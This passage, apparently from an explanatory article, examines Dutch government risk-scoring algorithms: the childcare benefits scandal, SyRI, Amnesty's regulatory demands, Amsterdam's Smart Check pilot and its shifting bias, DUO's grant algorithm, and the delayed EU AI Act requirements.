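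Compensation was slow. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused, and by June 2021 it had paid 19,000 of the 42,000 who had come forward. Amnesty International attributed the delays to poor cooperation between authorities, changing political demands and a procedure so complex that it was nearly unworkable, and warned that some parents would wait years. It also objected that the scheme did not compensate parents for the discrimination itself. Parents could take that complaint to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, but as of October 2021 the institute had postponed its hearings until it finished a general investigation.

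## What Koning asked governments to do, and the case for other approaches

Koning also discussed government algorithms outside Amnesty's press releases, in talks, on a panel and in a signed article. She mostly asked for regulation. Governments could keep using algorithms, but they would have to test and explain them, submit them to proper oversight and keep people's origin out of risk scores.

### Surveillance, SyRI and domestic violence

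Koning's Maastricht lecture was about surveillance during the COVID-19 pandemic. Maastricht University wrote in its announcement that apps could and should help save lives, for instance by spreading health messages, but that some governments were rushing to track individuals and even whole populations. It added that discrimination was at stake as well as privacy. The announcement was published before the lecture, so it shows the subject but not what Koning told the audience.

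Two later events dealt with SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a Dutch system for finding welfare fraud. According to NYU Law, the legislation let a potentially unlimited number of public authorities share data and run them through a risk model that flagged possible fraudsters. The government mainly used SyRI in low-income neighbourhoods where many residents had a migrant background. Unlike the benefits model, which scored people who had applied for benefits, SyRI could flag people because of where they lived and what data public authorities already held about them.

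Residents and civil society groups took the state to court over SyRI. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to respect for private life, largely because outsiders couldn't check how the system worked, and the government had to stop using it. Jelle Klaas, a lawyer for one of the groups, said at the Netherlands Helsinki Committee's panel in June 2021 that they had also wanted people to ask whether the state trusted its citizens.

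Koning, who was on the same panel, said people often trust data automatically, as they had with SyRI, even though society's biases end up in the data. According to the Netherlands Helsinki Committee, Koning wanted a more inclusive development process and a more critical attitude to technology. The talk at New York University in April 2022 was to cover SyRI, the benefits scandal, and why such systems persist after court rulings and political backlash.

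Someone at the panel asked how services could combine their data safely, since signs of domestic violence can be missed when each service keeps its own. Koning replied that "this situation cannot be resolved through the use of data". She said that the signs are extremely subtle, and that close contact and community initiatives are much more powerful than putting a whole neighbourhood under surveillance. In her view, a government that provided the right services wouldn't need a monitoring system.

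This is a good argument against building a SyRI for domestic violence, but it doesn't quite answer the question. A teacher, a doctor and a police officer who are each worried about the same child could share their concerns without anyone scoring the neighbourhood. The answer was given in a live discussion, though, so it would be unfair to treat it as a rejection of all data sharing.

### The demands and the reasons for them

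The article that Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva signed in 2021 contains the fullest list, with seven demands.

They wanted governments to carry out a human rights test before using an algorithm. The test would be compulsory so that authorities couldn't skip it, as the tax authorities did, and binding, presumably so that they couldn't ignore a bad result. Amnesty later added that both the developer and the authority using the system should do the test, because developers can't always foresee what officials will do with it. It said they should also repeat the test while the system is in use and consult people from the groups the system is likely to affect.

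Two demands were about openness. The government would list the algorithms it uses in a public register, and it would explain the logic and consequences of a decision to the people affected, however much an official had been involved. The second demand would close the gap in EU law that left parents without an explanation once an official had looked at their file. At the panel, Koning gave the simpler reason that families in the benefits scandal had waited months for an answer before it came out that an algorithm was involved.

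Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva also wanted governments to stop using black boxes and self-learning algorithms for decisions that significantly affect people's rights. In 2023 Amnesty specified that the ban on self-learning should apply once a system is in use. Developers could still train a model on past cases and test it, but it could not keep adjusting itself while officials relied on it.

The demand for stronger oversight also came from the benefits scandal. Amnesty argued that the existing supervisors had failed to respond adequately because they lacked powers, expertise or control over the algorithms in their sector. It wanted an independent body that could conduct its own investigations and issue binding decisions. It also called on governments to hold those responsible for violations to account and compensate the victims.

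The last demand was a legal ban on using nationality, ethnicity "or proxies thereof" to score possible suspects of crime or fraud. Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva objected that the tax authorities had generalised from some people's behaviour to everyone who seemed to share their origin. The word "proxies" makes this demand the most ambitious and the hardest to apply. Income, postcode and family size all correlate with origin to some extent, so banning everything that does would leave little to score. *Xenophobic Machines* made a narrower recommendation, covering nationality, ethnicity and other data related to origin. For characteristics that only look neutral, Amnesty's 2023 explanation relies on the law of indirect discrimination, which allows a difference in treatment if it is necessary and proportionate. This approach seems more workable than the signed article's wording.

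### The case for lighter rules

The Dutch government shared many of these aims but preferred voluntary instruments. The interior ministry commissioned a human rights assessment for algorithms in 2021. In December 2022 the government opened a public register of just over a hundred algorithms, and in early 2023 it set up a directorate at the Dutch Data Protection Authority to coordinate the various supervisors. The cabinet did not make the assessment or the register compulsory straight away because it first wanted to define which algorithms a duty to register should cover, and because the EU was preparing an AI law with its own requirements.

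The cabinet also declined to rule out origin as a criterion, arguing that there might be weighty reasons to use nationality or ethnicity in a particular case and that the law allowed this if other indicators counted for more.

The agencies that run these systems defend them on practical grounds. In February 2026 their network responded to a study it had commissioned, in NPD's *Bestuurlijke reactie op Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (2026). Agencies receive more applications and tax returns than their staff can check, so they have to choose which ones to examine. The network considers automated selection essential for making that choice and warns that switching it off could endanger services. Many of the agencies interviewed said that selection only determines which files staff look at first, and that staff then judge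 those files like any others. The network supports safeguards, including checks for discrimination, but wants time to work out how to apply them and fears that further rules would make the systems unworkable.

It is hard to dispute that an agency without data on ethnicity will struggle to test for ethnic bias, and NPD points out that it is unclear whether EU privacy law allows agencies to process such data for that purpose. But the argument that selection only sets priorities is weak. In the benefits scandal, a check could eventually lead to ruin, so it mattered who got checked. The study also wasn't representative, and some agencies were still finding out which selection tools they had.

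People who build these models argue instead that human officials also select people, and may be more biased than a tested model.

### Smart Check: an attempt to test bias out of a model

Amsterdam tested this argument with a model called Smart Check. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the model and data on how it had scored real applicants. They published their findings in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025).

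When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to investigators, who may request bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to choose which applications to investigate in place of caseworkers, hoping to investigate fewer people, catch more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

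The developers trained Smart Check's model on 3,400 earlier investigations. It scored 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. They left out nationality, gender and age, as well as known proxies such as postcodes, and chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. The city did a human rights assessment and entered the model in the public register. On paper, Smart Check met much of what Koning had asked for in 2021.

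The city considered the model fair if it wrongly flagged people from different groups equally often. In its first test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men. The developers had given it neither nationality nor gender, so other characteristics must have acted as proxies.

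To correct this, they reweighted the training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants who had made meaningful errors and more to Western applicants who had. The difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check while caseworkers reviewed the same ones. The model flagged more people instead of fewer and was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. It was also biased again, this time in the opposite direction.

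| Selection by | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals, women |
| First model, May 2022 | Non-Dutch nationals, men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | No difference between Dutch and non-Dutch |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch nationals, women |

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated that it had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

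Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that balancing the model for one characteristic wouldn't make it fair to people who combine several. Suppose, for example, that there are 100 honest applicants in each of four groups, and the model wrongly flags 20 Dutch men, 10 Dutch women, 10 non-Dutch men and 20 non-Dutch women. It has flagged 30 Dutch and 30 non-Dutch applicants, and 30 men and 30 women, so it passes the tests for both nationality and gender. But an honest non-Dutch woman is twice as likely as an honest Dutch woman to be investigated needlessly. The developers could test for that combination too, but then they would have to add age, children or neighbourhood, and the groups would soon be too small to measure.

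The pilot itself had this problem, because only some of the 1,600 applicants were wrongly flagged. Chance may therefore explain part of the reversal, and the pilot's manager wanted about another year of testing. That request was reasonable, but it gives some reason to doubt the method. If Amsterdam couldn't establish in a live pilot whether its model was fair, a small municipality has little hope of doing so.

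The builders still have a point about the alternative, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. "Why do we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents?" asked Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics. The city's Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients and their advocates, probably doesn't. It had opposed Smart Check as disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications are fraudulent, but one member, Anke van der Vliet, said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory too.

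Amnesty International argued in 2026 that no amount of testing can solve the problem, because the bias comes from society and from the choice of what to predict. The Smart Check trial is consistent with this view but doesn't prove it. It is good evidence that removing bias is difficult, even for developers who try hard, and that a system that is fair in tests may not be fair to real applicants. It also showed that testing can stop a bad system before it does much harm, which was the purpose of the safeguards Koning wanted.

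### Whether voluntary rules have worked

Two years after *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty reviewed the government's measures in *Algoritmebeleid kan nieuw toeslagenschandaal niet voorkomen* (Amnesty International, 2023). Parliament had voted to require both the human rights assessment and the register, but the cabinet had made neither compulsory. The register had grown to just over 200 algorithms, but it gave too little information for outsiders to judge whether any of them discriminated. The cabinet also planned to exempt law enforcement from having to register algorithms, although some of the worst harm from wrongful suspicion occurs there.

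Amnesty called the new supervisory directorate a "paper tiger" because it could only coordinate other supervisors and identify risks. This is slightly unfair, since the directorate is part of the Data Protection Authority, which had fined the finance minister over the benefits model. But the authority's power to fine comes from privacy law, and Amnesty wanted a body that could enforce every relevant human right.

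The courts had meanwhile moved closer to Koning's position on origin. Amnesty and others had sued the state over border checks by the Royal Marechaussee, a military police force. One of its profiles, the "Nigerian money smuggler", described a well-dressed, fast-walking person who didn't look Dutch. On 14 February 2023 the Hague appeal court ruled that ethnicity may play no part in choosing whom to check, even alongside other factors, because otherwise comparable people would then be treated differently. The state accepted the ruling. The same reasoning undermines the police's defence of the number-plate rule in Roermond, which was that a plate never produced a hit by itself. Amnesty International also applies the ruling to nationality, but this is less certain because the case was about ethnicity.

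A ban on using origin as a criterion wouldn't have been enough in the case of DUO, the agency that pays student grants. From 2012, DUO used an algorithm to look for students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while still living with their parents. The algorithm scored students on their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' address. Together these criteria can single out students with a migration background, even though none of them is nationality or ethnicity. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, halted the algorithm in June 2023 because of signs of indirect discrimination, about two years after the benefits scandal had brought down a government.

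The Data Protection Authority later called DUO's algorithm "discriminatory in nature without any substantiation" in its annual report, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). The report also said that "very little has changed" since the scandal. The authority also criticised the benefits agency UWV for illegally using an algorithm to detect unemployment fraud.

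By February 2026 the situation had improved slightly. In *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026), the authority welcomed the police's registration of the Crime Anticipation System, one of the systems the exemption might have hidden. But registration was still voluntary. Ministries had identified 370 algorithms in an inventory for the EU's AI law, while the register contained only 232 from central government at the end of 2025. Many municipalities had registered none. Almost a fifth of the entries added or changed in the second half of 2025 were for secure email or for anonymising documents, which were not the kinds of algorithm that had worried parliament.

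The authority's findings about the tax authorities are more troubling. In 2025 it found that they had based many of the selection criteria in their more than one hundred selection models on general experience or hadn't recorded the reasons for them. They had done a privacy assessment for only a small share of the models, although the law usually requires one. This is strong evidence against relying on goodwill, but it also weakens the case for simply adding legal requirements, because the tax authorities already had a legal duty and had recently been through a scandal that should have reminded them of it. A compulsory human rights test could be neglected in the same way unless someone checks that it is done.

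### The EU's AI Act

The cabinet had justified part of its delay by pointing to the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet, so an agency that began waiting for the Act in 2022 is still waiting. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the deadline for these requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, legislators wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines first.

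The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens had opposed a delay because organisations would feel less urgency to prepare. It also complained that the Netherlands had missed deadlines for setting up supervision and had not arranged funding for it. Vera Lúcia Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), argues instead that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic. She and the Dutch regulator want nearly opposite things, but both think the delay leaves the real problem unsolved.

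The amendments extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This may help agencies that want to test their models. The Dutch agencies had complained about legal uncertainty over a similar issue.

The Act also bans predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. "Solely" is an important limit, because authorities usually combine a profile with other information or leave the final decision to an official.

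### Amnesty's call for a ban

In June 2026 Amnesty went much further than the demands Koning had signed, calling for a ban on risk profiling in law enforcement, social security and migration. The ban would cover simple hand-written rules as well as self-learning models, and would apply even when a person makes the final decision. Until it becomes law, authorities should stop using and developing such systems, according to Amnesty International's *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders are in breach of international law* (2026). In 2021 Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva had asked only for conditions on risk scoring.

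Amnesty's Alexander Laufer said there is "no technical way to fix societal issues". Amnesty also argues that the predictions are too poor to justify the harm, because developers have to train models on proxies for fraud and crime, such as arrests or mistakes in applications.

The argument about proxies is persuasive, and the benefits model is a clear example. Amnesty overreaches when it says that research has "debunked" the claims about efficiency, because having little published evidence that the systems work doesn't prove that they don't. The agencies' network also overreaches when it calls the systems essential without giving any figures.

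Under a ban, agencies would still have to decide which files to check. Random checks would spread the burden evenly, but with a fraud rate of 3 percent, about 97 of every 100 would fall on people who hadn't cheated. Agencies could also follow up concrete signs in a person's own file, which Amnesty's definition of risk profiling doesn't cover. Amsterdam's caseworkers already look for irregularities of this kind, and Smart Check did no better than they did in the live pilot.
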